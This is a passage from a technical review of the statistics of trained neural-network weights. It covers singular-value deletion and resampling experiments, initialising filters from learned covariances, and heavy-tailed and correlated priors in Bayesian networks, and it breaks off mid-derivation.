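The singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into separate components. Each component measures how much of the input x lies along a direction v, multiplies the result by the singular value s, and adds it to the output along another direction u. Setting s to zero removes the component and changes the layer's output by a mean square of

s² E[(v·x)²].

The effect therefore depends on the input as well as on s. If s is 2 and the input along v is typically 0.5 in size, the mean squared change is 1, but if s is 0.5 and the input is typically 4, the mean squared change is 4. A spectrum shows only s, so it can make an important component look negligible.

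The performance measure affects how much of this change appears in the results. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2025) defines an image's classification confidence as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A correctly classified image stays correctly classified if the deletion changes every score by less than half of this confidence. Accuracy can therefore stay constant while the scores shift, whereas perplexity responds to any change in the predicted probabilities.

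### Small classifiers need few directions

Guth and colleagues studied the CIFAR-10 scattering networks described earlier, which are classifiers that use fixed wavelets as spatial filters. In a network with three hidden layers, they projected the rows of the second layer's weight matrix onto the leading eigenvectors of the rows' covariance. Keeping about 30 of the 128 dimensions was enough to preserve the network's accuracy. The discarded dimensions belonged to the part of the spectrum that follows the Marchenko–Pastur law.

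In a network with seven hidden layers, another test projected a layer's weights onto the principal components of its input, the directions along which the input varies most. The principal components worked nearly as well as the eigenvectors of the weight covariance, especially in early layers, and finding them requires no class labels for the images. The formula above makes this plausible, because a component that acts on weak inputs contributes little to the output. Each projection changed only one layer, so the results do not show that every layer could shrink this much at once.

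Other small classifiers stay accurate with only part of their spectrum. *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (2023) describes an MNIST classifier that kept its 98% accuracy with only the 60 largest singular values of its first layer, and recommends the Marchenko–Pastur edge as the cut-off. In *Why is topology hard to learn?* (2025), a small network that classified physical systems with 99.7% accuracy still reached 99% with only four singular directions of its first layer. These directions responded to edge states, which are quantum states at the boundary of a material.

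*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) compares an easy and a hard task on MNIST. Two singular values per matrix were enough for the easy task, but the hard task required more. In a version of the hard-task network with binarised weights, however, keeping only two or three singular values gave better accuracy than keeping more, apparently because binarisation had made the intermediate components harmful.

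### Networks can depend on random weights

A component can be necessary without being learned. Staats and colleagues showed this with fully connected networks that had three hidden layers of 512 units. They trained two on CIFAR-10, one of them in the usual way. For the other, they multiplied the last layer's scores by 15, so that tiny weight changes had large effects and the weights stayed close to their initial values. The first network reached 53% accuracy and the second 44%.

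Deleting the smallest 20% of singular values had almost no effect on the normally trained network but clearly reduced the other network's accuracy, even though that network's weights were still close to a random draw.

In a second experiment, they froze the first two of four hidden layers at their random initial weights and trained the rest. This network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all layers were trained. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers of both networks until the sum of the singular values had fallen by 80%. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the partly frozen one fell to random guessing. Its later layers had learned to use details in the output of the random layers, and the deletion destroyed those details.

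A drop in performance therefore shows that the rest of the network depends on a component, whether or not training shaped it. So the network may depend on a random-looking bulk, even though such a bulk is commonly treated as disposable.

### Deleting tenths of the spectrum in transformers

Staats and colleagues also tested the language model Pythia-410M. They ranked the singular values of each matrix by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They then deleted one group from all matrices of a single type, such as the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

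Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity substantially for every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, smaller singular values also contributed, but their contribution shrank with their size. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive to deletion overall. In the feed-forward matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting a tenth from the middle.

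The size of the deleted part cannot explain this. In a random 1,024-by-4,096 matrix, the smallest tenth of the singular values accounts for about 3% of the sum of squares, compared with about 9% for a tenth near the median. In Pythia's feed-forward matrices, some of the smallest values fall below the random range. Deleting them can do so much harm only if they act on strong inputs or affect outputs that matter especially to later layers. Strong inputs are a likely explanation, because the corresponding singular vectors overlap with the main directions of the layer's input, as described earlier.

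Staats and colleagues attribute the difference between matrix types to matrix shape. A random square matrix already has many singular values near zero, so setting them to zero changes little. In a matrix that is not square, all singular values start well above zero, and training can lower one to weaken a strong input relative to the others. Setting that singular value to zero removes the input entirely, when training had only weakened it.

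In the final version of their study, from 2025, Staats and colleagues report that deleting the singular values outside the range expected for a random matrix raised perplexity far more than deleting values inside it.

### Before and after fine-tuning

The effect of deleting small singular values also depends on whether they are deleted before or after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and deleted a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, which turn words into vectors. When they deleted the smallest tenth before fine-tuning, accuracy stayed within the variation between five training runs. Deleting the smallest tenth after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. Deleting the largest tenth brought accuracy close to random guessing in both cases. According to the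 final version of the paper, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning.

Staats and colleagues conclude that small singular values become important only after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning lets a model adjust its remaining weights to compensate for components removed beforehand, and not for those removed afterward. The small values may therefore have mattered before fine-tuning too, as they did in Pythia's feed-forward matrices without any fine-tuning. Testing BERT on its original task right after the removal, before any fine-tuning, would help separate the two explanations.

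The order of fine-tuning and compression may also explain a disagreement in earlier work. Hsu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned their models before compressing them and found that small singular values were essential. Sharma and colleagues (2023) deleted small singular values without further fine-tuning and found that performance sometimes improved. However, they edited selected layers, and editing a well-chosen layer could improve performance even if editing every layer would damage it.

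### Spectral surgery and its controls

Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values also changes the matrix more than deleting any other tenth, so some of the damage might come from the size of the change alone. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) added controls for this in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*. They deleted the top 1% of singular directions in 9 to 12 layers of each of four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-3-Mini. They chose the layers from the weights alone, before running any benchmark.

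For the query and key matrices, directions were deleted separately for each attention head, so a head with 128 directions lost two. Across the four models, the deleted top 1% of directions held 31–41% of the sum of squared singular values. In a random matrix the size of one Llama query head, two directions would hold only about 2%.

The table shows results for the query and key matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five reasoning benchmarks.

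| Change to the weights | Average score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | – |
| Delete the top 1% | 35.1 | 22.8 |
| Replace the top 1% with random directions, keeping the singular values | 50.9 | 7.0 |
| Add random directions with the same singular values | 54.8 | 3.1 |
| Add noise outside the top directions, matched for its effect on activation size | 54.4 | 3.5 |
| Delete the lowest 1% | 57.3 | 0.6 |

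Across the four models and five benchmarks, deleting the top directions always did more damage than the average of five random changes with the same singular values. The difference was statistically significant in 18 of the 20 cases. Reducing the top singular values further also did more damage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama scored 57.8 with its original weights, 46.8 with the top singular values halved and 32.7 with them deleted. Deleting the bottom half of the singular values left the score at 57.9.

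These controls rule out the size of the change as the whole explanation. Shihab and colleagues also conclude that the learned orientation of the top directions is responsible for the effect, but the third row of the table is hard to reconcile with this. Replacing the top directions with random ones removes the learned directions as completely as deleting them does. If the learned directions were indispensable, replacement should do at least as much damage as deletion, but it does less than a third as much. The overall size of the weights does not explain the difference, because deleting the top directions and scaling up the rest to restore the original size gave a GSM8K score of 31.9, slightly worse than deletion alone.

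The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because the study reports an average drop of 22.8 points from the query-key deletion in one comparison and 19.5 in another.

The measured damage also depends on the test. The query-key deletion that lowered the GSM8K score by 25 points raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.10. One wrong step can spoil a long solution, while perplexity averages over all the words in a text. In a sample of 400 problems, the deletion increased the share of answers that attached a value to the wrong person or quantity from 12% to 33%. It also lowered the score on a non-mathematical test of tracking people and objects through a long text from 73.6 to 61.8. The top directions therefore seem to matter for keeping track of information more generally.

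### Redrawing a network from its covariances

Guth and colleagues used resampling to test the Gaussian version of their rainbow model, in which the rows of each weight matrix are random draws with a learned covariance. If the model is right, new weights drawn from the same covariances should work about as well as the trained ones.

Each layer has to be redrawn to fit the one before it. A new first layer represents the same image with different units, so the second layer's covariance no longer refers to the right inputs. If only 30 of 128 directions matter, a randomly oriented set of 30 captures on average just 23% of the squared length of each important direction. The procedure therefore includes an alignment step:

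1. Start from one trained network. For each layer, record its activations φ(x) on the training images x and the covariance C of its weights across rows.
2. Draw the rows of a new first layer from a Gaussian with the first layer's covariance. Pass the training images through this layer to obtain new activations φ̂(x).
3. Find the rotation A, possibly with a reflection, that makes Aφ̂(x) as close as possible to φ(x) in mean squared distance. To do this, average the matrix φ(x)φ̂(x)^T over the images and write the result as PDQ^T, its singular value decomposition. The best rotation is A = PQ^T.
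4. Rotate the next layer's covariance into the new coordinates, which gives A^T C A, and draw that layer's rows from a Gaussian with this covariance.
5. Pass the images through the new layer, align its activations, and continue to the last hidden layer. Then either rotate the trained classifier in the same way or train a new one on the new activations.

A rotation is enough because the inner product between two images' activations in a wide layer is a sum over many units. By the law of large numbers, it is nearly the same for any large draw of units from the same distribution. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Reordering the units would not be enough, since a new random unit usually has no exact counterpart in the trained network.

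Guth and colleagues prove that the alignment error shrinks as the layers get wider, at a guaranteed rate that depends on how quickly the variance of the activations falls across principal components. In their trained networks, the variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the component's rank, the limiting case where the guaranteed rate drops to zero. The measured error still decreased with width in every layer of the scattering networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, it decreased in most layers, but in the last few it remained about as large as the activations.

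At the largest width tested, a trained scattering network with seven hidden layers reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images not used for the alignment. After its weights were redrawn, it reached 85% with the rotated classifier and 89% with a retrained one. The covariances thus preserve most of the performance, but the error rate rises from 8% to 15%, or to 11% with retraining.

This is better than most image classifiers built on similar unlearned features, which stay below 83%. However, Guth and colleagues cite one such classifier that reaches 90%, so high accuracy alone does not prove that the learned covariances are responsible. Giving the same network isotropic Gaussian weights and training only its classifier would be a more direct comparison.

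The result also holds only under favourable conditions. Narrower networks lost more accuracy when their weights were redrawn, and on ImageNet the Gaussian approximation was inadequate at the widths used in practice. Guth and colleagues point to evidence that some units in ImageNet networks specialise in particular visual concepts, which random draws from one Gaussian would not reproduce. The result also requires the fixed wavelets. Ordinary networks learn filters for particular orientations and spatial frequencies, and a single Gaussian blends these types together, as in the earlier example of horizontal and vertical derivatives. Guth and colleagues suggest a mixture of several Gaussians as a possible remedy.

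*Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2024) derives the test error of a redrawn network, with Gaussian weights and given covariances, when only its last layer is trained. The formula depends on the features through their covariances, which can be computed layer by layer from the weights. It also matched the learning curves of some networks trained by gradient descent. But the weights of those networks stayed close to their initial values, so the match is weak evidence about networks whose weights have changed substantially.

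### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

In the decomposition W = U diag(s) V^T, deletion sets some of the singular values s to zero and leaves the directions U and V unchanged. Resampling starts from the covariance W^T W/d, which equals V diag(s²) V^T/d and does not contain U. The redrawn matrix therefore keeps the input directions V and their strengths, apart from sampling noise, but has random output directions. Rotating the next layer then compensates for the new output directions.

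Deletion tests whether the network can do without a component, while resampling tests whether the individual units matter once the covariance is fixed. The success of the redrawn networks does not show that small singular values are dispensable, because the covariance includes them. In a feed-forward matrix with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, for example, the redrawn weights along any given input direction would typically have the intended variance to within about 2%, so an input that training had weakened would stay weak. Conversely, the damage from deleting small singular values in a language model does not show that its exact weights matter, since a redraw might preserve what the deletion destroys.

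The deletion results differ mainly because the tests used different matrices. In the small scattering networks, most of the spectrum is left over from the random initial weights, and the later layers don't need it. In Pythia's feed-forward matrices, training changed both ends of the spectrum. The type of matrix also matters within language models. Removing the smallest half of the singular values from Llama's query and key matrices did not lower its GSM8K score.

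Size is also an unreliable guide to a weight's effect on the loss at a finer scale. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread measures how virtual weights, the effective connections between parts of a transformer, affect the training loss. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, and removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01.

Researchers could combine the two methods in a language model by redrawing its feed-forward matrices twice, once from the full covariances and once from the same covariances with their smallest eigenvalues set to zero. If only the first version worked, the small singular values would matter, and the covariance would capture their effect. If both failed, the model would depend on something that a Gaussian with the right covariance does not capture.

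## Measured weight statistics used as initialisation and as Bayesian priors

Besides deleting or resampling the weights of trained networks, researchers have built the measured structure into networks before training, either in the random initial weights or in the prior of a Bayesian network. Networks with large depthwise filters learn faster, and often reach higher accuracy, when their initial filters have a covariance like that of trained filters. In Bayesian networks, some features of trained weights make good priors while others worsen performance, and the benefit depends on the method used to approximate the posterior.

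### Drawing filters from a trained network's covariance

In their covariance transfer method, Trockman and colleagues compute the mean and covariance of the filters in each depthwise layer of a trained network. They draw the filters of the corresponding layer of a new network from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance, and train the new network as usual. Setting the mean to zero makes little difference.

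They compared this method with the standard uniform initialisation and with copying the trained filters. They also ran each test with frozen filters, which keep their initial values while the rest of the network learns. Freezing makes the test harder because training cannot correct badly sampled filters.

The main test network was a ConvMixer with eight depthwise layers of 256 filters each, which first divides the image into 2-by-2 patches. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs, averaged over three runs. The "narrow source" is a trained network with 32 filters per layer. In the last column, the covariance comes from a formula instead of a trained network.

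| Filters | Uniform | Covariance, same width | Covariance, narrow source | Copied filters | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, trainable | 93.08 | 92.94 | 92.92 | 92.97 | 92.84 |
| 3×3, frozen | 92.38 | 92.55 | 92.27 | 92.47 | 92.09 |
| 9×9, trainable | 92.65 | 92.53 | 92.85 | 92.62 | 93.21 |
| 9×9, frozen | 90.04 | 91.34 | 92.00 | 92.05 | 93.00 |
| 15×15, trainable | 91.79 | 91.60 | 92.01 | 91.87 | 92.94 |
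| 15×15, frozen | 87.64 | 89.93 | 90.61 | 90.94 | 93.02 |

When the filters are trainable, initialising them with the covariance from a network of the same width mainly helps early in training. After 20 epochs, it raised accuracy by 0.4 points with 9-by-9 filters and 1.6 points with 15-by-15 filters, but after 200 epochs it gave no advantage. When the filters are frozen, the advantage lasts and was still 1.3 points with 9-by-9 filters and 2.3 points with 15-by-15 filters after 200 epochs.

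The narrow source worked better than the same-width source for every filter size above 3 by 3, which surprised Trockman and colleagues. One would expect the opposite, since 32 filters give a much noisier estimate of an 81-by-81 covariance matrix than 256 do. The estimate also has a rank of at most 31, so all the new 9-by-9 filters are combinations of a few dozen patterns. This restriction may help by removing noise. Another possible explanation is that a narrow network has to use every filter, while a wide one can leave many close to their random starting values. Computing the covariance from 32 randomly chosen filters of the wide network would help decide between these explanations.

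The covariances also transferred between networks of different designs:

- **Depth.** Trockman and colleagues interpolated the covariance matrices between layers to match a deeper network. For a 32-layer ConvMixer, the best source had eight layers, and sources with two or four layers also worked well.
- **Patch size.** Covariances from a network with 1-by-1 patches improved one with 2-by-2 patches. The reverse transfer worked less well than using a source with the right patch size, but still better than uniform initialisation.
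- **Filter size.** They padded or clipped the covariance matrix and interpolated it to the new size. This beat uniform initialisation for filters larger than 3 by 3, especially frozen ones.
- **Dataset.** Covariances from ConvMixers trained on ImageNet worked even better on CIFAR-10 than those from CIFAR-10 itself.

### A covariance from a formula

Trockman and colleagues then replaced the measured covariance with the formula described earlier, which combines a positive patch around each position with a negative patch at the filter's centre. Its only parameter is the width σ, which grows with depth:

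σ(d) = σ₀ + v d + ½ a d²,

where d runs from 0 in the first depthwise layer to 1 in the last. For the CIFAR-10 network above, they chose σ₀ = 0.08, v = 0.37 and a = 2.9, so σ rises from 0.08 to 1.90. By the formula, the central weight in the first layer has more than 250 times the variance of its neighbours, so the layer does little more than multiply each channel by a random number. In the last layer the central weight and its neighbours have almost equal variance, and the filters mix information from a wide area.

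For large filters, the formula worked better than both the measured covariance and the copied filters. Frozen 15-by-15 filters drawn from the formula reached 93.02% accuracy, more than a percentage point above trainable filters with uniform initialisation. A 16-layer ConvMixer initialised with the formula also reached 90% accuracy in about half as many epochs as with uniform initialisation.

This success is weaker evidence about trained weights than it seems. Copied filters have exactly the statistics of trained filters, so nothing should beat them if resemblance were all that mattered. Part of the formula's advantage must come from something else, such as the near-identity filters in its early layers, which let signals pass through a deep network. Trockman and colleagues also tuned the three constants on this network with frozen 9-by-9 filters, which favours the formula somewhat, although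 nearly every setting they tried beat uniform initialisation. Testing independent weights with the formula's variances would show how much of the gain comes from covariance and how much from concentrating variance at the centre.

*Correlated Initialization for Correlated Data* (2020) suggests why correlation itself might help, using a chain of one-dimensional convolutions with a constant input and no activation function. Independent weights in a filter partly cancel when the filter adds up its inputs, while identical weights do not. For filters of width 3 with weights drawn from a uniform distribution, the average size of the output is about 1.85 times larger per layer with identical weights, or about 460 times larger after ten layers. Larger independent weights would make up for this loss, but they would amplify fine detail as much as smooth patterns. Identical weights favour the smooth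 patterns that dominate natural images.

Weights can also be correlated between layers. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) derives the infinite-depth limit of networks with shortcut connections whose initial weights are correlated in this way. In that limit, the hidden state follows a differential equation driven by a Hermite process, a kind of random motion whose steps can remain correlated over long distances.

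### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the formula helped most in deep networks and with frozen filters. The table shows accuracy after 50 epochs, with the better of two settings of the formula.

| Network | Depthwise layers | Uniform, trainable | Formula, trainable | Uniform, frozen | Formula, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer, 512 channels | 12 | 67.03 | 67.41 | 60.47 | 64.43 |
| ConvMixer, 512 channels | 24 | 67.76 | 69.60 | 62.50 | 66.57 |
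| ConvMixer, 512 channels | 32 | 65.00 | 68.84 | 55.79 | 66.59 |
| ConvMixer, 1,024 channels | 32 | 72.18 | 74.98 | 64.94 | 73.12 |
| ConvNeXt-Atto | 12 | 69.96 | 68.06 | 51.43 | 64.52 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 18 | 75.99 | 77.11 | 64.17 | 75.21 |

The largest gain with trainable filters, 3.8 points, comes from a network that trains poorly from uniform initialisation. When the 512-channel ConvMixer grows from 24 to 32 layers, it loses 2.8 points with uniform weights but only 0.8 with the formula. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making deep networks easier to train.

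Longer training nearly removes the difference. After 150 epochs, the gain was 0.17 points for a ConvMixer with 1,536 channels and 0.07 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Realistic filters are also not always the best starting point, even when they come from the same architecture. In ConvNeXt-Atto with trainable filters, every alternative lowered accuracy after 50 epochs, including the measured covariance (68.83%) and copied filters (68.01%).

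### Why 3-by-3 filters gain little

Trockman and colleagues say that 3-by-3 filters have very little structure to transfer. Their results also show that leaving such filters random lowers accuracy only slightly. With uniform initialisation, freezing the filters lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 0.7 points if they are 3 by 3, but by 4.2 points if they are 15 by 15.

The number of weights makes this plausible. Any three patterns carry a third of the variance of an isotropic 3-by-3 filter, but only 1.3% at size 15 by 15. Useful patterns therefore make up much of a random small filter but very little of a random large one. The measured covariance can still help small filters a little in deeper networks. In a 24-layer ConvMixer with frozen 3-by-3 filters, covariances from a narrow source network raised accuracy from 93.71% to 94.28%.

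### The cold posterior effect

Unlike an initial distribution, which affects only where training starts, a prior directly affects a Bayesian neural network's predictions. The network multiplies the prior density of each set of weights by the likelihood, the probability of the training labels under those weights, and normalises the result to give the posterior distribution. It then predicts by averaging over many sets of weights sampled from the posterior. Raising the posterior density to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature, gives the ordinary posterior at T = 1 and a more concentrated, "cold" one at T below 1. If the prior and likelihood are right and the sampling is accurate, T = 1 should predict best. But in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 predicted much better at temperatures below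 0.1 than at T = 1, and a text classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2, a pattern called the cold posterior effect. Using a cold posterior is equivalent to counting each training example 1/T times and sharpening the prior to match. Bayesian theory gives no justification for this, so the effect suggests a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

### Heavy-tailed and correlated priors

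Fortuin and colleagues suspected the prior. They tested Laplace and Student-t priors (with ν = 3) because they had found heavy-tailed weights, and a correlated Gaussian prior because they had found spatial covariance. In the correlated prior, weights in different filters are independent, and two weights in the same filter at distance d have the covariance from the earlier worked example,

σ² exp(−d/λ), with σ = λ = 1.

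They sampled the posteriors with stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo, which follows noisy gradients so that the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at one point. They did five runs for each combination of network, dataset, prior and temperature. Each run lasted 2,700 epochs and gave 250 usable samples. The table compares each prior with the isotropic Gaussian.

| Network | Prior | Error and likelihood | Cold posterior effect |
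|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Laplace, Student-t | better in nearly all cases | removed or reversed |
| Convolutional, MNIST and FashionMNIST | Laplace, Student-t | similar at T = 1, worse at lower T | removed |
| Convolutional, MNIST and FashionMNIST | correlated Gaussian | slightly better | about the same |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Laplace, Student-t | worse | reduced |
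| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | correlated Gaussian | slightly better at higher T, clearly better at low T | larger |

The only exception in the first row was the Student-t prior on MNIST at low temperatures. The advantage of heavy tails in fully connected networks also held for other activation functions, for two to four layers, and for prior variances four times larger or smaller. It did not extend to all measures of uncertainty. Heavy-tailed priors made the network's confidence match its accuracy less closely on MNIST, and made the network worse at detecting unfamiliar images on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

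The convolutional networks' weights were also heavy-tailed, yet heavy-tailed priors did not help, which shows that copying a measured statistic directly into a prior can fail. One possible reason is that filters differ in scale, which can give a histogram of all the weights heavy tails. An independent Laplace prior reproduces that histogram but treats each weight separately, so it does not represent filters that are large or small as a whole.

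The second and fourth rows also show that a weak cold posterior effect does not by itself indicate a good prior. In these convolutional networks, the heavy-tailed priors removed the effect by making cold posteriors worse rather than by improving the ordinary posterior. The correlated prior enlarges the effect in ResNets because it helps most at low temperatures. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that ResNets tend to overfit at those temperatures and that the correlated prior reduces this overfitting.

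In the ResNets, the cold posterior effect may have little to do with the prior. These networks were trained with data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images, and the effect almost disappeared without it. Augmentation improved predictions considerably at low temperatures but not at T = 1. It changes the likelihood, not the prior, so better priors could not be expected to remove an effect that augmentation causes. The correlated prior generally performed best with and without augmentation.

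Fortuin and colleagues found that no prior was clearly best for regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. The Student-t prior had the lowest median error on four of nine standard datasets, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. A temperature of T = 1 was best on all nine.

### How far to trust the sampling

These comparisons assume that the samples come from the posterior. Fortuin and colleagues checked this with two temperature estimates introduced by Wenzel and colleagues. The kinetic temperature uses the sampler's momentum, and the configurational temperature uses the product of the weights and the gradient. Both should equal T on average. The kinetic estimates agreed well with T, while the configurational ones were less accurate at low temperatures. However, a sampler confined to one small region could still pass the kinetic check, because the momentum should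 have the same distribution whatever the posterior looks like.

A third diagnostic, split-R̂, compares the variation between independent runs with the variation within each run. It should be at most about 1.01, though an older rule allowed 1.1. The table gives the range across priors for two quantities.

| Experiment | R̂ of the loss | R̂ of the log prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.000–1.006 | 1.000–1.101 |
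| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.000–1.002 | 1.001–1.013 |
| ResNet-20, no augmentation | 1.109–1.125 | 1.195–1.404 |
| ResNet-20, with augmentation | 1.047–1.066 | 1.198–1.346 |
| Regression | 1.51–2.47 (quantity not specified) | – |

Sampling was good for the fully connected networks, except with the Student-t prior, which had a value of 1.101. The ResNet runs had not fully converged, and the regression runs disagreed so much that their ranking of priors means little.

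Fortuin and colleagues computed R̂ from the networks' outputs and the prior density, not from single weights. This choice is reasonable because of permutation symmetry, but it means that good R̂ values don't show that the runs explored the same weights.

They also argue that a good prior makes sampling easier, and cite the correlated prior's low R̂ in ResNets as evidence in its favour. Its R̂ was low without augmentation, but their main CIFAR-10 experiment used augmentation, and with it the correlated prior had the highest R̂ of the four priors for the loss (1.066) and the lowest only for the log prior.

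Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used a sampler that needs far more computation, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training set, and ran it on 512 processors. They found little sign of a cold posterior effect without augmentation, and similar performance with Gaussian, mixture-of-Gaussians and logistic priors. On CIFAR-10, R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities, but it was very large for some weights. The results agree with those of Fortuin and colleagues on augmentation, and they do not contradict the gains from structured priors, because a logistic distribution has only moderately heavy tails and all three priors treat the weights as uncorrelated.

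### When the approximation hides the prior

Sampling is too slow for most uses. A common shortcut, mean-field variational inference, gives each weight its own independent Gaussian and adjusts the means and variances to approximate the posterior. When Fortuin and colleagues repeated their ResNet experiment with this method, all the priors performed about equally, and much worse than with sampling. They suspect that the approximation is too crude for the choice of prior to have much effect.

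Fortuin later returned to the question with a wider range of methods. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested seven low-compute methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, without augmentation and at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. They compared Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors (the Cauchy is a Student-t with ν = 1). Although these priors differ greatly in tail weight, their accuracy curves nearly coincided within each method.

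The inference method and the temperature mattered much more. Mean-field methods showed a strong cold posterior effect even without augmentation, while methods that train a group of mutually repelling networks showed a weak one. The size of the effect therefore reflects the approximation as much as the prior.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that practitioners should choose the inference method and tune the temperature before working on simple priors. They do not conclude that priors are unimportant. They tested no correlated priors, so the most successful prior for ResNets has not been tested with most of these methods.

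### From SGD solutions to a prior

A prior should describe the weights before one sees the data, but Fortuin and colleagues designed theirs by looking at weights that SGD had fitted to data. They justify this as a rough form of expectation maximisation, a standard way to estimate the parameters θ of a prior:

1. In the expectation step, sample weights from the posterior under the current prior.
2. In the maximisation step, choose the θ that makes the sampled weights most probable under the prior.
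3. Repeat with the new prior.

Fortuin and colleagues carried out one round of expectation-maximisation by hand. They used SGD solutions in place of posterior samples, and in the maximisation step they chose a family of distributions after looking at plots of the weights.

This procedure uses the data twice, once to choose the prior and again to compute the posterior, which can make the network overconfident. Fortuin and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting, but argue that Bayesian neural networks usually underfit and that they took only the general shape of the prior from the trained weights. The second argument is persuasive for the correlated prior. They simply set its two parameters to 1, and a choice among a few families cannot carry much information about individual training images.

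A harder problem is that SGD solutions are not posterior samples. For example, a weight attached to a permanently blank pixel keeps its initial value under SGD without weight decay, but follows the prior in a posterior sample. A histogram of SGD solutions therefore reflects the initialisation as well as the data. Expectation maximisation with true posterior samples never makes the observed data less probable under the model, but this guarantee does not hold for SGD solutions.

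Fitting the prior on one set of tasks and testing it on another avoids using the data twice. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) did this in *Priors Matter* for deep Q-learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to predict the future reward of each action. They trained networks on 18 simple environments and found that a Laplace distribution fitted the weights of a hidden layer much better than a Gaussian did. A Laplace prior with the same standard deviation as the Gaussian prior then improved the performance of Bayesian agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, even though the researchers had tuned the other settings for the Gaussian prior.

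They also fitted a flexible distribution to the weights of each layer, using only environments outside MinAtar. This learned prior improved performance again and almost closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in three games, Space Invaders, Freeway and Asterix. The double use of data cannot explain that result. However, they did not match the learned prior's scale to the Gaussian's, as they had for the Laplace prior, so some of its advantage may come from a better variance rather than a better shape. The learned prior also treats the weights within a layer as independent, so the result does not show whether measured correlations would also transfer between tasks.

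### Correlated weights in infinitely wide networks

There is a separate, theoretical reason to prefer correlated priors for convolutional networks. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that a network with random, uncorrelated weights becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows. Its outputs for any set of inputs then have a joint Gaussian distribution, described by a covariance function K that measures how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together.

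Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk (2021), in *Correlated weights in infinite limits of deep convolutional neural networks*, show that independent weights cause a problem in this limit. Take a network with one convolutional layer, followed by an output layer that has a weight for each channel and image position. If C(p, p′) is the covariance between the output weights at positions p and p′, then for images X and X′

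K(X, X′) = Σ k(X_p, X′_p′) C(p, p′), summed over all pairs of positions,

where X_p is the patch of X at position p and k measures the similarity of two patches.

With independent weights, C is zero unless p = p′, so the network compares each patch only with the patch at the same position in the other image. If an object moves a few pixels, the network no longer detects the match. It behaves as if each position had its own filters, and so loses the benefit of sharing filters across the image. If the weights at all positions are identical, C is constant and the network compares every patch with every other, which is equivalent to mean-pooling each channel over the whole image. A covariance that decays with distance gives intermediate cases, in which nearby patches count as more similar than distant ones.

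Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk tested these cases on subsets of up to 10,240 CIFAR-10 images with a 14-layer and a 10-layer architecture. They varied the length scale λ of the correlations in the last layer. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate value of about 17 positions for both architectures. In the 14-layer network, the improvement over mean-pooling was modest but consistent and grew with the amount of data.

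A length scale of 17 has a different effect in the two networks because their last layers differ in size. The 14-layer network's last layer covers 32 by 32 positions, and with the covariance used, weights 17 positions apart have a correlation of about 0.48. The 10-layer network's last layer covers only 8 by 8 positions, so even weights at opposite corners have a correlation of about 0.73, which makes the layer close to mean-pooling.

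They also replaced the pooling steps in the 10-layer network, and the 3-by-3 convolutions after them, with correlated 6-by-6 convolutions. The modified network matched the original's performance with correlated weights but did much worse with independent ones. A designer could therefore adjust the amount of correlation continuously instead of deciding where to put pooling layers.

These correlations come from a formula with an adjustable length scale, not from trained weights. The argument also applies fully only in the limit of infinitely many channels, since a finite network still benefits from sharing its filters when its weights are independent. That may be one reason the correlated prior of Fortuin and colleagues brought only small gains at T = 1.

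## How training produces these departures

Trained weights depart from isotropy mainly because gradient updates are far from isotropic. Each update is a combination of the layer's inputs, and most of its size lies in a few directions. This accounts for much of the spatial covariance and many of the outliers. Another explanation is that the randomness of SGD gives individual weights power-law tails. This has a sound mathematical basis but weaker support from real networks.

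### Updates are combinations of inputs

For one training example, a layer computes h = Wx + b. Let δ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to h, often called the layer's error. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the weight from input j to unit i is δᵢxⱼ, so the gradient for the whole matrix is δx^T. SGD subtracts such products, and after any number of steps

W = W₀ − η Σ δx^T,

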